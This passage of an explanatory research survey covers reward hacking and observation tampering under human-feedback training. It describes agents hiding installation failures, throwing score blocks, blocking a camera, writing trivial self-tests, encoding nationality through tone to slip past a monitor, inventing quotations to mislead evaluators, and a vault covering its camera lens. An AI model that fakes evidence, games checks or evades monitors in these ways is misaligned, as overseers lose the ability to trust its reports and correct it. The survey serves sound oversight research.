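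Installing the drivers earns 1 point. A working CUDA installation earns another 10, and a failed one loses 5. The judge dislikes concealment, so a hidden failure loses a further r points. If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the failure. Let h be the judge's suspicion, the probability she gives to a hidden failure when she sees this quiet log. To her, the quiet log is worth

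(1 − h) · 1 + h · (1 − 5 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)

A log with an open failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. The agent gains by hiding a failure when the quiet log is worth more:

1 − h(5 + r) > −4, which means h < 5 / (5 + r)

This threshold doesn't depend on p, the chance of success, because the two commands look the same when the installation works. With p = h = 1/2 and r = 1, the plans compare as follows.

| Plan after installing the drivers | Real average return | Average return as it looks to the judge |
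|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA with a normal log | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Here the judge thinks a quiet log is as likely as not to conceal a failure, yet hiding still looks best. At r = 1, she would have to put that probability above 83% to deter hiding. If she put it at only 5%, hiding would look best until the penalty for a hidden failure exceeded 100 points, twenty times the penalty for an open one.

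Suspicion also penalizes honest agents whose logs show little. When CUDA has less than a one-in-three chance of installing, the best plan is to stop after installing the drivers. Suppose the chance is 10%, r is 1 and the judge's suspicion is 90%. Stopping is worth 1, but the judge values it at −4.4. Trying the installation openly is worth −2.5, and the judge values it correctly. Training therefore selects for overjustification, as the agent makes an attempt that will probably fail just to show that it has nothing to hide.

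In this range, standard training never reaches the right plan at any level of suspicion, provided CUDA has some chance of installing. Hiding errors always looks better than stopping, by p(10 + h(5 + r)), because an agent that stops always leaves a quiet log, while an agent that hides errors leaves one only when it fails and sometimes produces a visible success.

In a companion example, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. The default command records only errors, so an empty log can mean that the installation succeeded. If the judge is confident enough in that reading, training selects an agent that stops after Python and lets her assume NumPy was installed too. If she is too doubtful, training selects an agent that uses a command that fills the log with details she would rather not read.

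The agent that stops after Python hasn't tampered with anything. The log works as the designers intended, but the judge wrongly assumes success because it is optimistic. The agent that discards CUDA's error messages has changed how the log relates to failure, which is observation tampering if the designers wanted failures recorded. The theory covers both cases because it compares only the evidence and the events behind it. Securing the log against the agent would prevent the hidden errors but would not fix the NumPy problem.

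### Telling the algorithm what the judge believes

Standard training assumes that the judge saw everything. An obvious fix is to give the algorithm her beliefs on seeing each log, so that it can look for rewards that would produce her choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated human whose beliefs they knew exactly. They fitted rewards to the human's choice probabilities, with r set to 1, and computed the best policy for those rewards. The ten training runs in each setting always produced the same policy.

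| Task and chance of success | Judge's belief on seeing a quiet log | Standard training selects | Training with her belief selects | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Normal log |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Normal log | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% silent success | Stop | Default log | Default log |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% silent success | Detailed log | Default log | Default log |

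Standard training was wrong in all four cases. Modelling the judge's belief fixed three of them, but in the first case the agent kept hiding errors.

The learned human model failed because the judge can't tell two kinds of success apart. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent had asked to discard errors, so her choices reveal only the average value she places on the two outcomes. Suppose she thinks both are equally likely, and each is really worth 10. Rewards of 12 for a success with errors discarded and 8 for an ordinary success would lead to the same choices. With those rewards, hiding errors earns 4 on average and keeping a normal log earns 2.5. At these settings, hiding errors becomes the best policy once the first reward rises and the second falls by more than half a point each.

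The general result describes everything that the comparisons leave open. A return function G̃ fits the judge's choices exactly if

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. It must average to zero under the judge's belief for every piece of evidence she could see, and it must be possible to build it by adding up rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the comparisons determine the return function up to a constant. Otherwise, no algorithm can pick out the true one from the choices alone, even with unlimited data and a perfect model of the judge.

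In the NumPy example, the ambiguity is zero. The judge is unsure about only one log, which can mean either that the agent stopped after Python or that NumPy installed silently. The sequences she can identify determine the return for stopping, and the average value she places on that log then gives the return for the silent success. The CUDA example has ambiguity at both settings in the table, so the paper attributes the correct result in the second row to luck.

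Modelling the judge's belief can even lead to a worse choice. Suppose actions a and b leave the same evidence and are each worth 1, while c is recognisable and worth 2. Standard training correctly selects c. If the algorithm accounts for the judge's inability to tell a from b, and she thinks them equally likely, then values of 6 for a and −4 for b also fit her feedback, because their average is still 1. An algorithm that settles on those values selects a. It would need some further reason to prefer the safer interpretation, which the paper leaves to future work.

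Nobody will know a real judge's beliefs exactly, but a further theorem shows that where the ambiguity is zero, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a correspondingly small error in the inferred returns. Changing how the human chooses doesn't solve the problem in general. In one counterexample, no ranking of the evidence leads training to select the best action, c. This action usually leaves the same evidence as a worse action, b, but occasionally produces the recognisable outcome a. If the judge prefers the evidence that b and c share, training selects b because b always produces it. If she prefers a, training selects a.

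The repair also requires the training algorithm to have a fuller record than the judge, so that it can identify and penalise hidden failures. In the experiments, the algorithm has access to the true states. A developer could approximate this by giving it the agent's full command history while the judge reads only the log. If the algorithm also receives only the log, a hidden failure and an honest stop are identical inputs, so it must give them the same score however accurately it models the judge.

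### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security flaw, because it is unrealistic to expect people to assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. If a simulated robot hand hovers in front of a ball and an evaluator praises it for grasping the ball, the algorithm should attribute the praise to grasping.

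In this version, each feature has a true strength in each attempt, and the human has a belief about that strength. Her feedback is the sum of the believed strengths, each multiplied by the value she places on that feature. The true return is the same sum with the true strengths. An algorithm that knows both the true and believed strengths can work out her values from her feedback and then use them to calculate the true return. The earlier theory is the special case in which every possible step in the environment is a separate feature.

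Lang and Forré give the example of a reviewer who judges code by four features: security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. She sees four pieces of code and notices no security flaws, although one piece has one. Her feedback therefore contains no information about how much she dislikes flaws, and an algorithm could infer that she likes them.

Adding one example with a flaw she does notice solves the problem. Suppose she gives 2 points to code she believes is valid and has no other relevant features, and −3 to valid code with a noticeable flaw, so the flaw must be worth −5 to her. The algorithm can then give −3 to the code whose flaw she missed, even though she gave it 2.

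In general, the ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features the reviewer believes she has seen are varied enough to reconstruct every combination that can really occur. Lang and Forré call such a belief model *complete*. The reviewer can still miss flaws, provided that she recognises some and the algorithm has information on which ones she missed. When an agent hides flaws, the second requirement is the harder one to meet, because someone or something has to detect the flaw in the code that fooled her.

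Instead of her exact mental categories, the algorithm can use a different belief model that *covers* hers, meaning it can reproduce every pairing of true returns and feedback that her model allows. If the substitute is also complete, it leads to the correct returns. Lang and Forré propose building one from foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. These models would supply both the features of what really happened and the features a human would believe in.

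The proposal draws on work with sparse autoencoders, tools that translate a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. The paper calls it preliminary and presents no experiments. The proposal would depend on the foundation model representing the hidden facts and on keeping those facts separate from a simulation of what the human thinks.

### When the agent writes the evidence

Lang and colleagues assume that the evidence depends only on the state of the world and not directly on the agent's actions. They deliberately exclude agents that tell the judge what happened, and give the example of a system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures the owner that the assets are growing.

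The restriction matters because many agents write reports. A designer can sometimes fit a report into the theory by treating its text as part of the state, as the CUDA example treats a hidden failure and a logged failure as different states. But the human's belief then has to cover every text the agent could write, including an unusually persuasive excuse. The formulas would still apply, but nobody could list all the beliefs, and we can learn little from the software examples about what an agent would write if it could write anything.

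The theory also simplifies by assuming one human with fixed values who calculates average returns and makes errors of a regular kind. Lang and colleagues consider these assumptions optimistic and expect the problems with real people to be at least as bad.

### A helpful assistant that withholds information

In all these examples, training rewards the agent for the judge's impression of its work. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an assistant that shares the human's goals could still have a reason to keep anything from her. In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows her preferences. Each may see only part of the world.

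In one of their examples, the assistant reveals its errors instead of hiding them. Its attempt to install CUDA succeeds half the time, and it can switch on a log that shows the user the result. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 point if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without the log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing and gets 0. With the log, she runs it only after a success, for an average of 0.5. The assistant shares that reward, so it switches the log on. Because the user acts on the evidence, a false impression would lower the reward they share, whereas in the installation example of Lang and colleagues, the human only scored the attempt and the agent gained from a false impression.

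Emmons and colleagues call an action *observation interference* if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but would have given the human a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone who had the first could produce the second from it, perhaps by adding random noise, but not the other way round. The definition doesn't refer to the designers' intentions, so a search tool that shows only the three best results may interfere with observations without tampering with them, if its designers wanted the short list.

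If the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't, the pair always has an optimal way to act without interference, because the human can take the fuller signal and ignore whatever the interference would have removed. Emmons and colleagues identify three incentives for a well-meaning assistant to interfere.

An assistant may interfere with what the user observes because it has private information to communicate. Suppose a user asks for a list of available CUDA versions. The assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software, but it can only remove entries from the list. If four versions are available and one is compatible, a user who picks at random from the full list succeeds a quarter of the time. Removing the three incompatible versions guarantees success. Every optimal pair of strategies in this game involves interference. Interference is unnecessary if the assistant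 can send unlimited messages that take no time or effort, but real messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

The assistant may also tamper with observations to learn the human's preferences. For example, a user is choosing between two computers on a shared cluster. Both specialise in ordinary processing, but the assistant can make one look as though it specialises in graphics processing. The assistant learns from her choice which type she prefers, and uses this later when it makes a more important choice for her. She could have revealed the same preference through an agreed code, such as picking the first machine if she prefers graphics processing, but people are unlikely to have such a code ready. If the user and the assistant can send each other messages, the assistant doesn't need to tamper.

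*Human error* provides the third incentive. A user has to choose between two options for a command, one worth 0 and the other worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual page says which option is better and by how much, while a short summary says only which is better. In the model, the user makes more mistakes when less is at stake. With the manual, she chooses correctly 99.9% of the time when the difference is 7 and 73% of the time when it is 1, for an average value of about 3.86. With the summary, she always treats the difference as 4, the average, so she chooses correctly 98% of the time and gets about 3.93. The gain is small, and the manual gives the better result if her choices are close to random. The calculation ignores the manual's length, which may be the better practical reason for a summary.

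A simulation shows how interference can lead to worse choices. A human chooses one of five products, each with two qualities that add up to its value. She sees one quality of every product, and the assistant sees the other quality of some of them and can hide products from her. When the assistant has no private information, each additional hidden product lowers the average value of her choice. When the assistant knows more, hiding more products becomes worthwhile, but only up to a point, because she can't use what she knows about a hidden product. When she chooses almost at random, the assistant does best to hide four products and leave her one.

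### Less information and false beliefs

Judging single actions can make interference look more harmful than it is. A user who doesn't know why entries are missing from the CUDA list has lost information, but if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can work out from the short list which versions will work, which she couldn't do from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for a whole policy, assuming the human knows the policy when she interprets the evidence. They prove that every assistance game has at least one optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant's policy doesn't interfere in this sense. However, the assistant's best policy can still interfere when the user simply picks her favourite computer or makes the errors in the manual example.

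Withholding information also doesn't have to create a false belief. Suppose an assistant deletes every message about an installation that works half the time. A user who knows this can't tell whether a particular installation worked, but she can correctly put the chance at 50%. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that a human who knows the rules of the game and the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs, meaning that events she considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. If the policy changes over time, she also has to know how it changes. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because interference makes her less certain without making her systematically wrong. A user who takes the disguised computer at face value lacks this knowledge and ends up with a false belief.

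Lang and colleagues show a matching result in the theory of observed returns. Under conditions they call unrealistic, where the human knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly about it, J_obs equals J. She may misjudge a single attempt, but her errors cancel out on average, so the agent can't gain by looking better than it is.

A frozen human model is especially unlikely to meet these conditions. Suppose people provide their comparisons when 5% of quiet CUDA logs conceal a failure, and they know it. With r at 1, they correctly value a quiet log at 1 − 0.05 × 6 = 0.7. The agent then trains against a model of their judgments and learns to attempt every installation and hide every failure. Each quiet log now conceals a failure with a real return of −5, but the frozen model still gives it 0.7, while an open failure gets −4. A live judge who found out about the change could lower her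 score for quiet logs to −5, which would make hiding a failure worse for the agent than showing it. A frozen model can't make that correction, although freezing it does prevent the agent from making the judge more lenient.

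## What trained agents have done to the evidence they are judged on

The installation logs were worked examples, so they can't show whether real training produces such tricks. An early case suggests that it does. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes agents that OpenAI and DeepMind trained on human judgments in simulated environments. People compared pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour, and the agent trained against a reward model learned from their choices. The system collected more comparisons where the reward model was least certain. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to train a simulated figure to do a backflip.

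In another task, a robot was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it held its hand in front of the object, where from the camera's angle the hand seemed to have a grip on it. People and the model that learned from them judged the robot from video alone. The robot won their approval without doing the task, even though it had no way to flatter or pressure anyone.

As with the rubbish behind the sofa, it is unclear whether this counts as observation tampering. The designers expected the hand to pass in front of the camera, but from this position the picture looked much the same whether or not the hand held anything. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. The evaluators had wanted a real grasp all along, so their standards didn't need correcting.

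### Blocks that store the score

Most simulated environments deliver the reward through a channel that the agent cannot reach. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a three-dimensional environment without that protection. The agent collects apples, and the distance between two blocks on the floor stores its latest score. The judge sets the score by moving one of the blocks, but the agent can also pick up and throw either block. Moving the block that the judge repositions corrupts only one reading, while moving the other corrupts every reading from then on.

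An agent that throws a block changes the judge's verdict after it is given, not the evidence behind it. REALab can also expose the evidence to tampering. In one design, the judge calculates the reward from a meter that counts the agent's points, and the meter's reading is stored in separate blocks, so the agent could corrupt that reading. But for a judge that rates individual actions, Kumar and colleagues passed the agent's view of the scene directly to the judge, because blocks can't hold enough information for an image.

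Uesato and colleagues used REALab to compare training methods. Small apples were worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a door was worth 10 and ended the episode. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent received the points for apples through the blocks. With the *approval* methods, it received ratings that took into account the long-term consequences of its actions. These ratings came from a fixed neural network that stood in for a human supervisor. The network had learned the task with secure rewards and was not designed to penalize tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the score the agent read ever differed by more than 10 from the score the judge had written.

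The comparison covers two families of algorithm. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probability of each action directly, while Q-learning estimates how good each action is.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average points for the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
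| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a secure channel could gain nothing from the blocks, so its 6% presumably came from bumping into them by accident. The ordinary agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples.

Approval alone removed most of the tampering. Each rating already covers an action's later effects, so the algorithm only has to maximise the next rating, and the agent gains nothing by walking towards a block it could move later. The agent still grabbed blocks beside its route.

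*Decoupled approval* deals with those blocks as well. At each step, the algorithm draws two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out one, and the judge rates the other. Suppose the judge rates picking an apple 1 and throwing a block 0, and a throw adds 10 to the next rating. With ordinary approval, throwing earns 10 and picking earns 1. With decoupled approval, if the agent throws a block with probability q, the rating for picking averages 1 + 10q and the rating for throwing averages 10q, so picking stays ahead by 1 however often the agent throws.

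In symbols, let δ(s, k) be the honest rating of query k in state s, and c the corruption caused by the action the agent carried out. The policy-gradient update is, on average,

average of (δ(s, k) + c) · ∇log π(k | s) = average of δ(s, k) · ∇log π(k | s)

Here ∇log π(k | s) is the direction in which to adjust the policy's parameters to make k more likely. It averages to zero over the queries, and c doesn't depend on the query, so the term with c disappears.

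The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every query's rating, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for many real settings. Faked evidence would often violate it. If an agent holds a photograph of a clean room in front of the judge's camera, the judge will rate "stop" high and "keep cleaning" low, so the fake changes which action gets the higher rating. Decoupled approval protects the delivery of the score, but it doesn't correct a score that is wrong because the judge saw a fake. The tampering rates in the table wouldn't reveal that error either, because they compare the score the judge wrote with the score the agent read.

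The experiment with the tampering detector applies more directly to faked evidence. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on labelled examples to recognise tampering, then used it to penalise the agent and to end any episode in which tampering seemed more likely than not. The detector caught every episode with tampering by an agent that had trained without it. An agent that trained against the detector learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time. This agent tampered undetected in 46% of all episodes, which was more than half of the episodes in which it tampered.

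In the room-cleaning example, the agent had no reason to stage photographs if the judge rejected just over 20% of the staged ones. That calculation assumed the fakes stayed the same. When an agent keeps training against the detector, the share of old fakes the detector caught can greatly overstate the share of new ones it will catch.

### A blocked camera

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can block the camera monitoring its task. The agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole in the corner of a four-by-four grid. A camera at the other end of the hole's row ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. It can block the camera's view with one box, push the other into the hole unseen, and then push in the first. The second box adds as many points as 100 steps would subtract,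 and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so blocking the camera increases the agent's score whenever there is time to push in both boxes.

The score here comes from a simple program that counts the boxes correctly. The agent corrupts the camera's view, which is used only to decide when the episode stops. The case combines this tampering with an error in the scoring rule, which counts a second box that the designers didn't want.

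Blocking the camera brings no immediate reward. Agents learn to do it under ordinary reinforcement learning because early actions get credit for later rewards. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) instead trains each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The overseer estimates how useful the action will be without seeing what it led to. In a causal influence diagram, ordinary training leaves a directed path from each action to every later reward, while MONA keeps only the paths to that step's reward and approval.

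In the grid, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from the behaviour of an ideal agent that pushes in a single box. Agents that received this approval still learned to block the camera when they optimised over many steps, but not when they optimised over one. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports rates from the released results for neural-network agents. Ordinary training led to the camera trick in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0% and 99.9%.

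The overseer's approval depended on the true positions of the boxes, so blocking the camera couldn't mislead the overseer. An overseer who relied on the camera would be easier to mislead. Farquhar and colleagues also say that MONA doesn't prevent undesired behaviour that is rewarded within a single step. The agent can still gain by convincing a human rater that its next action will turn out well, and one false sentence might be enough.

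### Evidence the agent writes itself

Farquhar and colleagues ran two further experiments with a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, as the agent. A frozen copy of the publicly available model did part of the judging. The agent could influence what this judge read but not how it judged.

In one programming experiment, the agent read a problem description, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote the solution. The frozen model rated each test on whether it was valid and correct, but not on whether the tests covered the problem. The reward for the solution depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed.

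After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the agent wrote trivial tests. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, with a list already in order, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it settled on repeating one test and having the program return a constant. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests it never saw. With MONA, the agent earned a lower measured reward from the same raters but did better on the separate tests, because MONA did not give the test-writing step credit for an easy pass later.

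Each repeated test was correct, and the frozen model's standards gave no reason to mark it down. This part of the trick exploited that gap. But the final score used the test results as evidence about the program, even though they no longer depended on whether the program could sort. This is observation tampering by the criterion Everitt and colleagues propose, because replacing the useless program with a working one would not have changed the results.

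In the other experiment, the agent summarised loan applications and then, seeing only its summary, accepted or rejected them. A frozen monitor read the whole summary and penalised any hint of the applicant's nationality. The invented data rewarded discrimination, because the "correct" decision matched the applicant's nationality in every case but their cash flow in only 70%. The reward was +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that relied on cash flow could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

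Ordinary training produced an agent that scored higher than cash flow alone allows, while receiving almost no penalties. It had learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. It made the same finances sound more worrying for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then rejected the English applicant. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the agent's score fell sharply. With MONA, the agent scored about as well as cash flow allows, and changing the nationality made little difference.

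The researchers then changed MONA's approval step by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary and using that decision as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, this time to the frozen copy. Freezing the copy fixed its behaviour but did not stop the agent from learning what would sway it.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. It still used tone instead, which suggests that the monitor had not taught it to hide nationality. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

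Developers look for related behaviour in their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes tests for reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want.

### Convincing people the agent never met

A trick that works on a human model might look absurd to a person. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained language models against substitutes for human judgment, then showed the models' work to held-out humans, people the models had never interacted with.

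In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The judge during training was a reward model. One version was trained on people's ratings of such arguments, and another on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and the judge was a program that ran the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

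The researchers then hired 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. The researchers paid them more for correct verdicts. These judges approved more of the models' work after the models were trained, although its correctness barely improved.

| Task and judge in training | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong work approved, before and after |
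|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of the failures doesn't explain the rise. Carelessness by the students doesn't explain it either, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

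In the question-answering task, the models invented quotations and statistics as evidence both before and after training, but the early inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the later ones were more convincing. On a question about open-access publishing, the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented figures, and an evaluator replied that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The evaluators also had the original passage, which the model could not alter, but it was about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and they had three minutes.

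The evidence in the programming results was real, because the trained model's incorrect programs did pass the three to five tests that evaluators wrote, including tests not used in training. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% but failed the first test the evaluator tried. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators relied more on testing. This is an example of deceptive inflation, in which the work looks better to people and they overrate it more.

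As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models on whether their work was actually correct. Those models improved at the tasks, and when their work was wrong, it misled people far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found what they call major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They describe this counter-evidence as partial, but argue that the bugs alone are enough to put the conclusions in doubt.

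The objection is to how the models were trained, not to how people judged their work. If it is right, the error rates still show that work selected by a badly flawed judge can mislead people who had no part in the training, but not that standard training from human feedback has this effect. The models were also small, at about 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time might have caught more of the errors.

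*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a language model before and after training on human feedback. After training, more than 80% of its answers received the top rating of 5 from evaluators, an increase of 48%. On a test set called Marketplace, the model also used four kinds of misleading language more often: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering. Paltering means misleading someone with true statements, so a check for false sentences would not catch it.

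*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) points to a possible remedy. Participants judged answers from an AI that was right half the time, with 25 people seeing each kind of explanation. The study measured *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was very high when people saw only arguments for the answer, and lowest when they saw arguments for and against it. The AI was equally accurate in both cases, so seeing both sides helped people judge the same answers better. The study didn't train a model to win approval under these conditions, so it doesn't show whether the advantage would last once an agent had learned to write weak arguments against its own answers.

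### Silence and false claims of success

An agent that fails can admit it, say nothing, or claim to have succeeded. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) measured how often language models trained with reinforcement learning stayed silent about failure or falsely claimed success, and tested a remedy called failure-conditional anchoring. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the remedy made no detectable difference to the average rate of either. In a model with 7 billion, it reduced both, but removed silence more completely than false claims of success.

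The remaining false claims are harder for a judge to deal with. She can mark down silence, as she could a quiet CUDA log, but she has no reason to suspect a false claim of success that reads like a true one unless she has other evidence. Automated judges already tend to err towards approval. In one comparison on computer tasks in *OSReward* (2026), 88% of their errors were passes given to failed work.

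The measurements depend on a program that detects whether a model has admitted a failure. The program mistook a correct answer for an admission in only 1.5% of cases, but it agreed with human readers on 80 of 97 examples (about 82%), which is too low to support conclusions from small differences between models.

### What the cases show about an isolated judge

The programming experiment in MONA is the clearest test of isolation. The agent couldn't change the frozen model that rated its tests or the rule that counted how many the program passed, but ordinary training still taught it to produce evidence that hid its failures. The agents in Wen and colleagues' study couldn't influence their evaluators' standards either, although doubts about the training make the study weaker evidence.

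These cases show that isolating the judge isn't enough, but not how often an agent would fake evidence in ordinary use. Farquhar and colleagues designed their tasks so that a trick was available and would be rewarded. They also told the programming agent that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, so that training would have something to improve, and they suspect this affected what it learned.

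None of these experiments replaces a live human with a human model while leaving the evidence open to corruption. Heath's pilot study comes closest to changing the judge alone. It replaced MONA's exactly calculated approval with a learned judge made of two simple models. One predicted the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, the other predicted the probability that it belonged to the camera trick, and the reward was the difference between the two. In the best run, the agent never used the trick, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The learned judge also received the true state of the grid, and the approval it replaced had been calculated rather than given by a person.

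A direct test would train the same agent under four conditions, with either a live person or a model of that person as the judge, and with evidence that the agent either can or cannot alter. It would have to measure attempts to influence the person separately from attempts to fake the evidence. If trained agents behave like the one in the room-cleaning example, replacing the person with a model should reduce flattery and increase faking, but only where the agent can alter the evidence.

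The result could also favour the live person, because she can learn to distrust a fake that a frozen model keeps accepting. How much this helps depends on how often she finds out what really happened, so the experimenters would have to decide how often to let her check the room.

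## The faked diamond and the reporter that imitates a human judge

In the experiments so far, researchers could find out what the agent had really done by reading the true state of a grid or running a fuller set of tests. In their report on eliciting latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues consider an agent whose plans are too complicated for anyone to check. Their example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. It has so many sensors and machines that its owner doesn't know how to operate them, so an AI system does. The owner watches the diamond through a camera.

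The system has three components:

- The *predictor* receives the camera images so far and a possible sequence of actions. It predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions.
- The *learned human model* scores the predicted images. Developers train it on the verdicts of people who have watched such predictions and judged whether the outcome looked good.
- The *search* tries many sequences of actions and selects the one whose predicted images score highest.

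The vault carries out the plan a with the highest value of H(P(v, a)), where v is the video so far, P is the predictor and H is the human model. The judge is isolated because this is current-reward-function optimisation, the design that Everitt and colleagues tested on their grid of rocks and diamonds.

### How the search selects the fake

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the human model gives 10 points to images of a safe diamond and 0 to images of an empty pedestal. A thief is on the way, and the search compares three plans.

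| Plan | Chance that the camera shows a safe diamond | Average score | Chance that the diamond is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20% | 2 | 20% |
| Lock the doors and trap the thief | 90% | 9 | 90% |
| Put a picture of the diamond over the lens | 99% | 9.9 | 20% |

The predictor is correct that a covered lens will show a diamond, and the human model is correct that a person who saw those images would approve. The search then compares the averages and selects the picture, and the thief probably leaves with the diamond. This doesn't require the system to prefer theft. No component has made an error, so training the human model on more verdicts would not change the 9.9.

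A stronger predictor can make this worse. A weak one can predict the effects of simple actions only, which people can follow themselves, but a strong one might predict that thousands of small adjustments to the machinery will end with a convincing replica on the pedestal, while anyone reading the list of adjustments would see nothing wrong. Christiano and colleagues treat a person the owner sends in to look as one more sensor. In the worst case, the vault incapacitates that person and forges their report.

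### What the predictor has to represent

The system that selects the fake also contains the information needed to expose it. Suppose two plans both let the thief take the diamond, but only one covers the lens. The camera will show a diamond under that plan and an empty pedestal under the other. The predictor can get both images right only if its internal calculation depends on whether something covers the lens. The tampering is therefore part of that calculation, even though it is a latent variable for the owner, who sees only the images.

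This argument doesn't show that the predictor represents everything the owner would like to know. Once a picture covers the lens, the images stay the same wherever the diamond goes, so training only on images does little to make the predictor track the diamond. But the predictor still has to represent that the images no longer depend on the room. Christiano and colleagues point out that this would be enough. An owner who learns that the camera isn't showing the real room can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

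They therefore propose adding a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. Before scoring a plan, people could ask, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter truthfully answered "no" for the plan with the covered lens, that plan would score low, and the search would select the plan that traps the thief.

### Two reporters that fit the same training data

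Developers can train a reporter only on questions whose answers they know. The obvious approach is to let a weak AI operate the vault, so people can follow everything it does. The weak AI might sometimes tamper with the camera, but clumsily enough for people to notice. People label these cases, the reporter learns to match the labels, and the developers hope it will also answer truthfully when a stronger AI does something people can't follow.

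Christiano and colleagues at first find this hope plausible, because translating what the predictor already represents may be the most natural way to answer. To see how it could fail, they suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which ones directly affect the probabilities of others. The two networks can represent the world with different variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" and "abroad".

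A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It finds the point in space that contains the diamond, checks which of the person's categories that point falls under, and answers accordingly. A *human simulator* ignores most of the predictor's variables. It works out what a person would conclude from the predicted images and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer. The two reporters answer the question about the pedestal as follows.

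| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a convincing picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

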